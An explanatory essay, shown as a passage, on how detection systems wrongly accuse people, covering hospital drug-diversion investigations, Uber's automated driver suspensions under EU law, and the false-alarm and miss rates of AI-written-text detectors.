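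Comparing nurses with their peers has a similar problem. New writes that suspicion often begins when someone's figures stand out from those of colleagues. New also lists behavioural signs, such as arriving early, staying late, volunteering for overtime and helping with other people's patients, and says thieves are often "award winners". Many honest nurses fit this description, and those who work extra shifts handle more drugs. An investigator who treats frequent overtime and a high number of drugs handled as separate signs may be counting the same long hours twice.

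A hospice nurse lost her job because an auditor misunderstood her work. According to Slote Law, the firm that defended her, a patient's family accused her of stealing pain medication, and her employer audited the records of ten patients. The auditor, a nurse manager with no practical experience of hospice care, concluded that the nurse had ordered narcotics too early and too often. Experienced hospice nurses order narcotics before patients need them so that dying people do not have to wait. The employer fired her and reported her to the nursing board. After a three-day hearing, an administrative law judge dismissed the charges.

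Talking to the unit's manager could catch this kind of mistake early, because the manager may know that the nurse had the sickest patients that week or that no witness was available. *Combating drug diversion* recommends giving the nurse manager a deadline to resolve a discrepancy before a wider team from pharmacy, nursing and human resources takes over. One hospital described in Pharmacy Purchasing & Products includes the manager of the area under review on its team, which meets within 24 to 48 hours after a possible theft is discovered. But managers can be biased for or against the nurse, so someone should check what they say against the staffing records.

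### Interviews that aim for an admission

If the records still look suspicious, the team interviews the nurse. Wolters Kluwer's *How to conduct effective interviews* (2025) recommends giving as little warning as possible, on the theory that surprise produces more genuine reactions. It also advises interviewers to watch for signs of deception, return repeatedly to gaps in the story and present the nurse with a choice, which it calls a "fork in the road moment". Russ Nix, who advises the company on such investigations, is a former undercover narcotics agent.

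The guide emphasises compassion and warns interviewers not to prejudge guilt. But it also says the conversation must centre on "confirming what the data and evidence suggest", and promises that its approach makes a confirmed diversion more likely. A good interview should also make the hospital more likely to clear an innocent nurse. Watching body language won't help much with that, because people who fear a false accusation get nervous too, as they do in polygraph tests.

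*Drug Diversion Interviews* (2021), by the interviewer-training firm WZ, recommends ruling out excuses in advance. The interviewer withholds the evidence, starts with harmless questions about procedure and asks whether the nurse is comfortable with her documentation. If she says she has been doing it for years, she can no longer blame bad charting for the missing doses.

This works against an innocent nurse too. Most nurses probably think their charting is fine, but about half of the variances in Bluesight's data came from incorrect entries. A nurse who confidently says so and then sees her mistakes may look like a liar.

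Withholding evidence keeps a thief from fitting her story to the records. But an honest nurse can hardly explain a dose of fentanyl from six weeks ago without looking at the chart. An interviewer could get most of the benefit of withholding evidence by first recording the nurse's account, then showing her the records and giving her time to respond before anyone makes a decision.

### What a confession proves

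Knight and colleagues call the value of an interview "key" and cite a Mayo Clinic estimate that about 75% of suspected diversion investigations have ended in a confession. In Bluesight's data, hospitals confirmed only 1,517 cases by any means from roughly 33,000 investigations. Even when a patient or colleague had reported the person, they confirmed only 30%. If the Mayo Clinic estimate held for investigations in general, there would have been nearly 25,000 confessions.

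The two figures can both be right if they measure different things. Mayo may have counted only cases that reached an interview after strong evidence turned up, or only those in which the person proved to be a thief. Bluesight's total includes thousands of routine reviews. The 75% might therefore be how often guilty people confess, but it cannot be the chance that a flagged nurse is guilty.

A high confession rate also doesn't show that the confessions are true. Suppose that 75% of guilty nurses and 2% of innocent ones confess (the 2% is invented). In Bluesight's data, 5% of software-triggered investigations confirm theft. If a hospital interviewed 1,000 nurses who each had a 5% chance of guilt, about 38 thieves and 19 innocent nurses would confess, so about one confession in three would be false. If each nurse had a 30% chance of guilt instead, 225 thieves and 14 innocent nurses would confess,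 and only about one confession in 17 would be false. Hospitals should therefore look for other evidence before the interview and not rely on the interview to provide it.

An innocent nurse might confess if she thought that confessing would get her treatment instead of dismissal. Perhaps more often, she would admit to something smaller, such as discarding a drug without a witness, and the interviewer would treat it as a confession to theft. The Energy Department's polygraph programme had the same problem when employees who failed the test admitted only minor infractions.

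An investigator can check a nurse's confession by asking for details nobody has told her, such as which doses she took and how she hid the thefts, and comparing her answers with the records. This is a second reason to withhold some evidence at first. If she can only repeat what the interviewer has told her, the confession adds little to the alert.

### What a drug test can and cannot show

A positive drug test can show that a nurse has taken a drug, but not that she stole it from the hospital. She may have a prescription, which a medical review officer checks for in regulated workplace testing. A negative result does not rule out theft, because the nurse may sell the drugs or have last taken them a week ago.

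Drug tests are particularly likely to miss fentanyl. Standard opiate screens detect morphine and similar compounds, so a laboratory needs a separate test for fentanyl, and even that may find nothing a few days after a single dose. Software-triggered investigations last 63 days on average in Bluesight's data, so a test at the end of one reveals almost nothing about the transaction that caused the alert.

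If such delays meant that a test caught only 40% of thieves, a negative result would lower a 5% chance of guilt to about 3%. That helps an innocent nurse somewhat, but it gives a hospital that was already suspicious little reason to change its mind.

Waiting for a test result can also damage a nurse's reputation. *Nurse Cleared of Diverting Narcotics Considers Suing* describes a nurse who passed a breath test and a urine test. The urine result took four days, although her employer's own laboratory usually needed half an hour. Meanwhile, a colleague told other nurses and doctors that the hospital had taken her off the floor for stealing narcotics. The hospital cleared her but did not apologise.

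### Suspension and reports to the authorities

The previous edition of the ASHP guidelines tells hospitals to have a way to remove from patient care any worker who may be impaired and cut off their access to controlled drugs, if necessary before the investigation ends. Acting that early makes sense for someone who can barely stay awake, because the next patient could be in danger within minutes, but it makes less sense for a nurse who only has a high score. If she were suspended throughout a software-triggered investigation of average length, she would be off work for nine weeks.

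The same edition recommends telling people about a case in stages, according to what the investigation has found so far. A badly chosen interview room can reveal the case to others too early. Wolters Kluwer describes a case in which a manager interviewed an intensive care nurse in an office in the middle of the unit. The nurse swore at the manager, was told to hand over keys and badge, and threw them at the manager. The hospital called security, and patients, relatives and colleagues saw or heard what happened.

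Hospitals must also report to outside authorities. *Drug diversion and impaired health care workers*, published by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, lists the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the state licensing board, the police and the pharmacy board among those to notify. According to 2014 slides published by HCCA, a healthcare compliance association, hospitals have one business day to report any theft or significant loss to the DEA. That is far too little time to finish an investigation, but the hospital has to report because the drug is missing and does not need to decide first who took it.

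A report to the licensing board accuses a particular nurse and can affect her work at every other hospital. The previous ASHP edition says that hospitals should treat diversion as theft and refer it to the police and the relevant boards, even if the worker is addicted. That edition also tells hospitals to plan for reporting people who leave during an investigation, so resigning may not end the matter.

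A hospital may not need to prove theft to fire someone. *Nurse Who Violated Hospital's Medication Policies Loses Bias Claim* (Deschenaux, 2021) describes a nurse who lost a discrimination case after her hospital fired her for breaking its medication rules. An investigation that finds no theft can still find broken rules. Bluesight's confirmed cases include people whom hospitals disciplined, so some of these people may be nurses punished for bad record-keeping rather than theft.

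Few wrongful accusations appear in public court or licensing-board records. The nurse with the delayed urine test never had a board case because her employer had no proof to report. Her story is public only because she told it. The hospice nurse's case began with a family's complaint, not a software alert.

In the best-documented award, a West Virginia jury gave Susan Nutter more than $1 million, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The jury found that Thomas Hospital had wrongfully fired her and defamed her by reporting discrepancies in patients' charts to the nursing board. The case apparently did not involve drug theft. Nutter's lawyer argued that she had complained about other nurses calling in prescriptions without a doctor's permission, which the hospital's lawyer disputed. The verdict suggests that hospitals should be wary of investigations started by managers who already have a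 quarrel with the nurse.

### Asking for an explanation first

Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York, tried asking clinicians to explain a mismatch before anyone acted on it. Kayria Ahmad presented the results at an ASHP meeting, and NADDI, an association of diversion investigators, republished a news report about them.

Every day, staff compared the controlled drugs in patients' electronic records with those taken from the dispensing cabinets. When the two did not match, staff emailed the clinician and the clinician's department head to ask for an explanation. Ahmad and two pharmacy managers judged the replies. Clinicians with a feasible explanation kept their access to the cabinets. If no explanation arrived within 72 hours, the hospital suspended the clinician's access and sent the case to its diversion committee.

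Between 19 February and 17 June, the audit found 45 discrepancies in 1,179 transactions, or 3.8%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Explanation | Discrepancies |
|---|---|
| Incorrect entry in the patient's record | 12 |
| Drug not disposed of correctly | 11 |
| Forgot to chart a dose | 10 |
| Mistake at the cabinet | 10 |
| Miscommunication between clinicians | 1 |
| Leftover drug returned to the wrong cabinet | 1 |

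The explanations cover all 45 discrepancies, and the news report mentions no confirmed theft. The team identified one clinician with repeated discrepancies. According to the report, discrepancies fell from 33% of transactions to 13% over about four months, which is impossible if they made up only 3.8% overall. The percentages may be monthly shares of the 45, in which case the monthly count fell from 15 to 6. Even that decline would be only modest evidence that the emails improved charting, because the first and last months were incomplete and there was no comparison group.

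An innocent clinician usually loses a few minutes and is embarrassed by an email that their boss also receives. Ahmad thought some people were scared at first. But clinicians get the evidence while they still remember the shift, and they keep working. The main danger is that someone who is ill or on holiday will miss the email. A nurse with four days off between shifts could lose access before she sees it. The hospital could prevent this by starting the 72 hours at her next shift.

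A thief can also give a plausible explanation. Reviewers might accept "I forgot to chart it" once or twice, so the hospital has to look for repeated excuses and check some of them against other evidence. The early warning may help some thieves hide later thefts, but it may persuade others to stop.

The process would be much harder to run across a whole hospital. Beth Israel's audit found about one discrepancy every two or three days, while the average hospital in Bluesight's data has about 62 variances a day. If department heads received 62 emails a day, they would probably stop reading them. A larger hospital could send routine mismatches only to the clinician at first, and involve the department head if the clinician doesn't reply or the problem recurs.

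### The thefts that Sentri7 missed

Staff at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed a thief whom the software had missed, according to a June 2026 KFF Health News article republished by CBS News. Around 30 June 2025, colleagues in the surgery centre saw a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words, swaying with his eyes closed and nodding off on his feet. He failed a drug test within days, and the hospital fired him.

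He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The hospital audited his records for those four months and found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs. It also found other inconsistencies between the drugs dispensed and the recorded waste that the state nursing board said the software should have flagged. The board put his licence on probation while he attended drug counselling. His confession is much stronger evidence than one that follows an alert alone, because his colleagues' observations, the drug test and the audit all support it.

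The board's order said Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at Erlanger, but gave no details. Kristy Drollinger, a Wolters Kluwer executive, told KFF Health News that the software has no learning phase, because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. She was speaking generally and did not discuss Erlanger.

Vidals suspected user error, since tracking leftover drugs is "the most basics of basics" for such software. Jacob Smith of Johns Hopkins also found the failure hard to understand, but he said the software is weak in operating rooms because clinicians dispense and chart drugs differently there. His explanation does not rule out a bad set-up.

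The software may have missed thefts partly because most of them left no mismatch to find. The nurse must have taken fentanyl dozens of times, yet the audit found only about five cases of missing drugs, along with other inconsistencies. If he recorded the leftovers as discarded and kept them, the amounts would balance. New warns that theft from waste "may be difficult or impossible to detect". That would explain why the software missed some of the thefts, but not why it missed those that the hospital later found in the same records.

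Erlanger's alert logs and software settings might settle the question, but the hospital has not released them. It prepared a statement about Sentri7 and then withheld it, while Wolters Kluwer said only that it remained confident in its software. Hospitals must report stolen drugs to the DEA, but the reports are confidential and don't have to mention any software that failed to detect the theft. Three diversion experts told KFF Health News that they had never seen such a failure publicly documented. This one became public because Tennessee's health department included the nurse's case in a routine release of disciplinary orders.

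## Uber's fraud alerts and the staff said to review them

Hospital guides generally tell managers to check a nurse's records before suspending her, but the ride-hailing company Uber suspended some of its European drivers before checking. Between 2018 and 2022, its software automatically suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber also closed some accounts permanently. It said two employees had to agree before it closed an account, but in 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a formality.

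### What the software flagged

According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud when they seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare or to have accepted a trip without intending to complete it.

Both offences depend on the driver's intentions, which the software must infer from trip records. A driver may take a longer route because a road is closed or the passenger asks to stop at a shop. A driver may abandon an accepted trip because of a flat tyre or because they couldn't find the passenger. The driver can often explain what happened in a sentence, and the passenger can sometimes confirm it. A reviewer who looks only at the trip data has the same evidence as the software and will tend to make the same mistakes.

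A fraud alert could lead to temporary suspension or permanent deactivation, which ended the driver's contract. Uber also deactivated drivers for low customer ratings. The legal findings differ for each of these actions.

| Action | Who decided, according to Uber | Who decided, according to courts and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | Uber stresses that these suspensions were usually brief | Software alone (Dutch authority, 2026) |
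| Permanent deactivation for suspected fraud | Two employees, who had to agree | Two employees (District Court, 2021); in effect software alone for three of four drivers (Court of Appeal, 2023) |
| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | Never software alone | Sometimes software alone (Dutch authority, 2026) |

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

All these findings rest on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article forbids, in principle, any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing access to an app is significant for someone who earns a living through it.

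The article lets a company automate such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or a law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that European regulators' guidelines treat a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. Under the guidelines, then, a company can't escape the article by having an employee click "approve" on every alert. Metikoš (2023) adds in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that the guidelines require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

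When a reviewer lacks the time, evidence, authority or inclination to overturn an alert, the review is nominal and does not count under Article 22.

### Two courts, one procedure

Four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for fraud between 2018 and 2020 took the company to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Three worked in Britain and one in Portugal. They wanted to know how Uber had decided to deactivate them, and argued that software had made the decisions.

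Uber described a two-stage procedure. Software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. A specialised risk team then investigated each fraud signal, following internal protocols that required employees to consider facts besides the software's output. Uber deactivated an account only if two members of the team agreed.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021 and ruled that Uber's decisions had followed "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. The court did not test whether the review worked. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description. At the time, Gellert and colleagues considered the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions.

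A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers in a separate case, but that ruling is just as little evidence of how good the review was, because the court gave judgment by default. Uber did not appear, and said it had learned of the case only the week before, according to ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm*.

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding about human review for three of them. It ruled that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The lower court had accepted the same procedure, but the appeal court required evidence that Uber's employees had carried it out properly.

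Several things were missing:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, as BDK Advokati reports.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side.
- Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees" were, according to the passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The employees worked at an office in Krakow, Poland.
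- Uber gave no examples or figures to show that the risk team contacted drivers in such cases, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary.

Uber's own privacy notice also weakened its case. At the time, the notice gave deactivating fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that the interview took place. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. Uber had also told the driver what the alleged fraud was, while its messages to the other three gave no details.

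An interview is a reasonable sign that a person was involved, but it doesn't show that the driver's answers could have changed the outcome. Some of the hospital guides recommend interviews designed largely to obtain an admission. A court could learn more by asking what the interviewer knew beforehand, whether they checked the driver's explanation, and how often the company drops the case after such interviews.

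The judges assessed how Uber had made its decisions, so a driver who had committed fraud could still win such a case. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and noted that the ruling concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

### When two reviewers are no better than one

How much protection comes from requiring two people to agree depends on how independent their judgements are. Suppose the software raises 1,000 fraud alerts and 900 are false. (The numbers are invented because none of the rulings or reports includes Uber's error rate.) Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in five.

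Review processes can all satisfy the rule that two employees must agree and still differ widely in how many innocent drivers Uber deactivates. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm about one false alarm in 25, and Uber will deactivate 36 innocent drivers. If they read the same data, follow the same protocol and always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer will catch none of the first's errors, and Uber will deactivate 180. If both approve whatever the software flags, Uber will deactivate all 900.

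A company can make the reviewers' errors more independent by hiding the first reviewer's conclusion from the second. It could also give the reviewers different evidence, for instance by having one call the driver.

The share of alerts that reviewers overturn is a useful check on their work. In the example, good reviewers would overturn about 900 of the 1,000 alerts. If they overturned only 20, the company would have to believe that at least 98% of the alerts were correct, or admit that its reviewers were rubber-stamping them. A high overturn rate is weaker evidence that the reviewers are careful, since a bored reviewer can also clear people at random. Experiments are better than courts at measuring whether reviewers catch a machine's errors.

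### Getting an explanation out of Uber

The appeal court also ordered Uber to tell the three drivers how its software had assessed them. Uber objected that the details were trade secrets and would help fraudsters avoid detection. The second concern is serious, because a driver who knew that the system flagged any route 20% longer than the shortest one could stay at 19%. But the court held that these objections did not justify withholding everything, and it required Uber to disclose which factors it considered and roughly how much weight each had "at an aggregate level". This would let a driver dispute an alert without learning the exact thresholds.

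The Amsterdam District Court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had not complied. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, says that for two drivers Uber had supplied more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

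The appeal court decided that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the software's logic applies only to fully automated decisions. A company that adds a genuine human reviewer therefore owes the driver less explanation, even if the decision relied mostly on the software. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers the Austrian data protection authority's, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated. The fourth driver, who got an interview, also lost the claim for information.

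*Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, objects more broadly to relying on such rights. It argues that EU data laws treat workers as autonomous individuals who can protect themselves once they have information, although their employers have power over them. The three drivers' experience supports this. With help from a union and a campaign group, they won their case years after Uber cut them off, and two of them then had to go back to court for the explanation.

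### The fine of August 2026

In 2020 the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has a headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority announced its decision on 21 August 2026.

The authority found a more basic problem than the appeal court had. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, there was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and when it deactivated drivers, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings. The authority therefore did not need to decide whether a reviewer had been careful. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

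Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated decisions to deactivate drivers permanently, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate. But according to DutchNews.nl (2026), Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did, though the phrase may be the reporter's. If the appeal reaches this question, Uber's internal records of who closed each account should be better evidence than either statement.

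Uber argued that the fine was too high, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected, so the actual amount per driver is unknown. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and it comes to about 1.85% of the company's 2025 revenue, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

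Uber has appealed, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines that arose from the same French complaint. The fine may well shrink, because an analysis from May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines regulators had announced. The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the automated deactivations, and Uber says its current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions.

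The low-rating cases show that adding a person may not help much. In Australia, Uber Eats employees removed a delivery rider after his customer rating fell below 85%. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the workplace tribunal found that they had focused on the rating without considering the rider's side, and called this "illogical and arbitrary". The tribunal ordered the company to restore his account. The employees made the decision themselves, but they apparently did little more than apply a threshold, which software could have done.

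### The Dutch authority's test for a real review

The Dutch authority had begun to define meaningful human intervention before it fined Uber. In draft guidance from March 2025, it said that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when a case warrants it. The second requirement is harder to meet because a company can give reviewers authority by rewriting a job description, but they may never use it if clearing a driver requires an extra form, or if a manager blames them when a driver they cleared turns out to have committed fraud.

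Under this test, an employer would need to show what its reviewers did in particular cases. Useful records would include what evidence each reviewer opened, how long they spent, what the driver said and the reason for the decision. These records would also have supplied most of what the Court of Appeal found missing.

In April 2026 the authority published a second draft, on how to explain automated decisions. It covers how explaining a system in general differs from explaining one person's case, and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. A driver needs both kinds of explanation, because knowing that the system considers detours doesn't help much without knowing which trip it flagged.

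Rights that people have to claim for themselves can easily go unused. The authority's survey found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which sets stricter rules for companies like Uber. It covers people who find work through an app, and its rules on automated management protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

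The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It therefore covers temporary as well as permanent suspensions, and has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. The protection from punishment addresses reviewers' willingness to overturn alerts, a concern that is often missing from review procedures. The platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers at least every two years, and must involve the workers' representatives.

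A platform that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. This applies whether software made the decision or only supported it, so adding a reviewer does not free the platform from giving reasons, although it can under the appeal court's reading of the GDPR. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written answer. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

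Two weeks is a long time for a driver with rent to pay, and the directive does not require the platform to restore the account while it reconsiders. The quality of the original decision therefore matters more than the right to have it reviewed.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In March, the law firm Linklaters focused mainly on the directive's other major requirement, a legal presumption that many platform workers are employees, which has been more contentious. A directive generally binds governments and cannot be enforced directly against a private company, so drivers in any country that missed the deadline must wait for a national law before they can rely on the new rules against Uber.

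### Changes to Article 22 and the AI Act

The directive adds protections for platform workers, but the European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 for everyone. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also state that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

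A company that says automation is "necessary" for a contract must currently explain why its staff could not do the job. Uber would find that difficult, since it says its staff already review permanent deactivations. The amendment would remove this requirement, though Uber would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. The amendment was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. If it becomes law, the directive's rule that only a human may suspend or deactivate workers will matter much more.

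The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor workers, evaluate them or decide whether to end their contracts. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to defer to the machine (automation bias). Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

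Meeting these duties would not necessarily satisfy Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can count as automated even if the developer and the employer have done everything the Act requires and the reviewer knows about automation bias. It draws on a 2023 ruling about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, in which the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, producing a fraud score could be an automated decision about a driver if reviewers nearly always follow the score. A company would then have to look at how its reviewers behave as well as how it trains them.

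The AI Act may also not cover some simpler detectors. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people, and Uber described ERAF as a system with dozens of rules. Article 22 and the directive apply to automated decisions of any kind, so a company can't avoid them by using older technology.

### Does continuing fraud justify suspending drivers first?

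Uber's best argument for automatic suspension is that fraud continues while staff investigate. A driver who is overcharging passengers can overcharge more of them before the review is finished. A bank may block a card within seconds of a suspicious payment for much the same reason, and most customers are glad that it does.

We can test this argument with the earlier decision rule, which weighs the harm of suspending an innocent person against that of leaving a guilty one at work. Suppose a suspended driver loses €150 a day and a driver who takes needless detours overcharges passengers by €30 a day. Suspension is then justified only if the chance of guilt is above 150/(150 + 30), or 83%, and few detectors of rare events produce alerts that are correct nearly that often.

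Making the suspension shorter doesn't change this threshold, because both harms grow with time. An innocent driver loses less from a two-hour suspension than from a two-week one, but the shorter suspension also prevents less fraud. Uber's point that its suspensions were usually brief is relevant to how much harm it did, and perhaps to the size of the fine, but it doesn't show that suspending drivers was right. Uber can also refund overcharged passengers later, which further weakens the case for suspending drivers immediately.

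The argument is much stronger for other kinds of fraud. If a driver and an accomplice were charging €2,000 a day in fake trips to stolen cards, the threshold would fall to 150/2,150, or about 7%. It would be lower still if the alert suggested that a stranger was driving under someone else's account, since passengers could be in danger. A company that suspends drivers for every type of alert responds to a suspicious detour the same way it responds to a stolen card.

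Even when speed matters, a person can usually check an alert before a driver is suspended. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to check an alert about stolen cards, and the fraud costs €200 an hour. The delay costs about €33 if the driver is guilty, and the employee's time might cost €5. If nine in ten alerts are false and the check clears half of those, it saves drivers an average of about €67 in lost earnings per alert for each day a suspension would have lasted. The check will sometimes clear a guilty driver by mistake, which reduces the benefit, but for most alerts the check is likely to be worth the delay.

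It is hard to have enough employees available to review alerts at three in the morning. If an alert waits twelve hours for its ten-minute check, a thief can keep stealing for most of the night. Companies could keep a small team on duty for the most dangerous types of alert and leave the rest until morning, letting those drivers keep working in the meantime. They could also take a narrower interim measure, such as withholding the disputed part of a fare, which would cost an honest driver a few euros instead of a day's income.

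European law leaves some room for the objection. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, so a government could in principle permit immediate automatic suspensions, with safeguards. The Platform Work Directive is less flexible, because it requires a human to take the decision to suspend. (US rules on workplace drug testing also limit an employer's freedom to stand workers down before a reviewer has verified the result.)

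A ten-minute check would be poor grounds for permanently closing a driver's account. The driver is already suspended by then, which stops any fraud, so the company has time to show the driver the trips in question, listen to the explanation and give the case to someone who did not order the suspension.

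## Detectors of AI-written text and the writers they accuse

Publishers, literary agents and companies that hire freelancers now use software to estimate whether a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) wrote the work submitted to them, and some have dropped writers over the result. The best of this software is far more accurate than it was in 2023, but its alerts are still hard to check. A finished text comes with no separate record of who wrote it, and the accused writer rarely has a witness, whereas an Uber driver accused of a needless detour may have a passenger who can explain it.

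### How the detectors work

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is. Early detectors used those estimates to judge existing text. The simplest method described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) feeds a text to a language model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. For a text of n words:

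average log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word n)]

Each probability takes the preceding words into account. A high score means the text was predictable, so the detector labels it AI-written. But people also write predictable text. Someone writing in a second language often sticks to common words and safe constructions, and a product description follows a formula no matter who writes it.

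Newer detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples to distinguish human text from machine text. GPTZero trains a neural network on large collections of both. Its competitor Pangram, which many publishers use, pairs each human document with a "synthetic mirror", a text that a language model wrote to match it closely. The pairing stops the classifier from relying on the topic. Pangram's developers then look for human documents that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

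A classifier can still mistake a person's plain prose for a machine's. Language models learned to write from competent, tidy human prose, so their output resembles the work of a person who writes tidy how-to articles. If the classifier's training examples include few second-language writers, it may also misclassify their writing as machine-generated.

### The failures of 2023

In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven early detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only about 12% of them, even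 though AI had now helped write them.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its own detector in January 2023. OpenAI reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Some of the best-known stories of accused freelancers come from these years. Mind Matters (2024) describes Kimberly Gasuras, a writer for 24 years, who lost her job after a detector flagged her work, although she had not used AI. Gizmodo interviewed an Ohio copywriter who took maintenance work at a local store after his client of three years dropped him over a detector score of 95%. These stories are good evidence of how clients behave, but not of how accurate detectors are now.

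### False alarms are now rare, but misses are not

The most informative recent test of Pangram, in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), found that it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. With only one error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. But Pangram missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, the lowest and highest shares of any field, and the share depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote them. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), but that figure covers AI-generated text, which is easier to catch than a human draft that AI has edited.

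Other tests also found few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without error. This sample is too small to prove much, since a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would make no mistakes on 200 human texts about 13% of the time.

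Developers may also train detectors on old web pages and published abstracts, so tests on such text could make a detector look better than it is. College admissions essays are a fairer test because applicants seldom publish them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and found very low false-alarm rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag, but much higher rates when "mixed" counted too. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence results multiplied the rate by about ten. A client who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is therefore using a detector that is much less accurate than advertised.

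The table applies several false-alarm rates to 10,000 manuscripts, 100 of them AI-written. Both that share and the assumption that modern detectors catch 60 of the 100 are invented, though the 60 is consistent with the results on rewritten abstracts.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | AI manuscripts flagged | Honest writers flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier, 2023 | 9% | 26 | 891 | 3% |
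| A mediocre modern detector | 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
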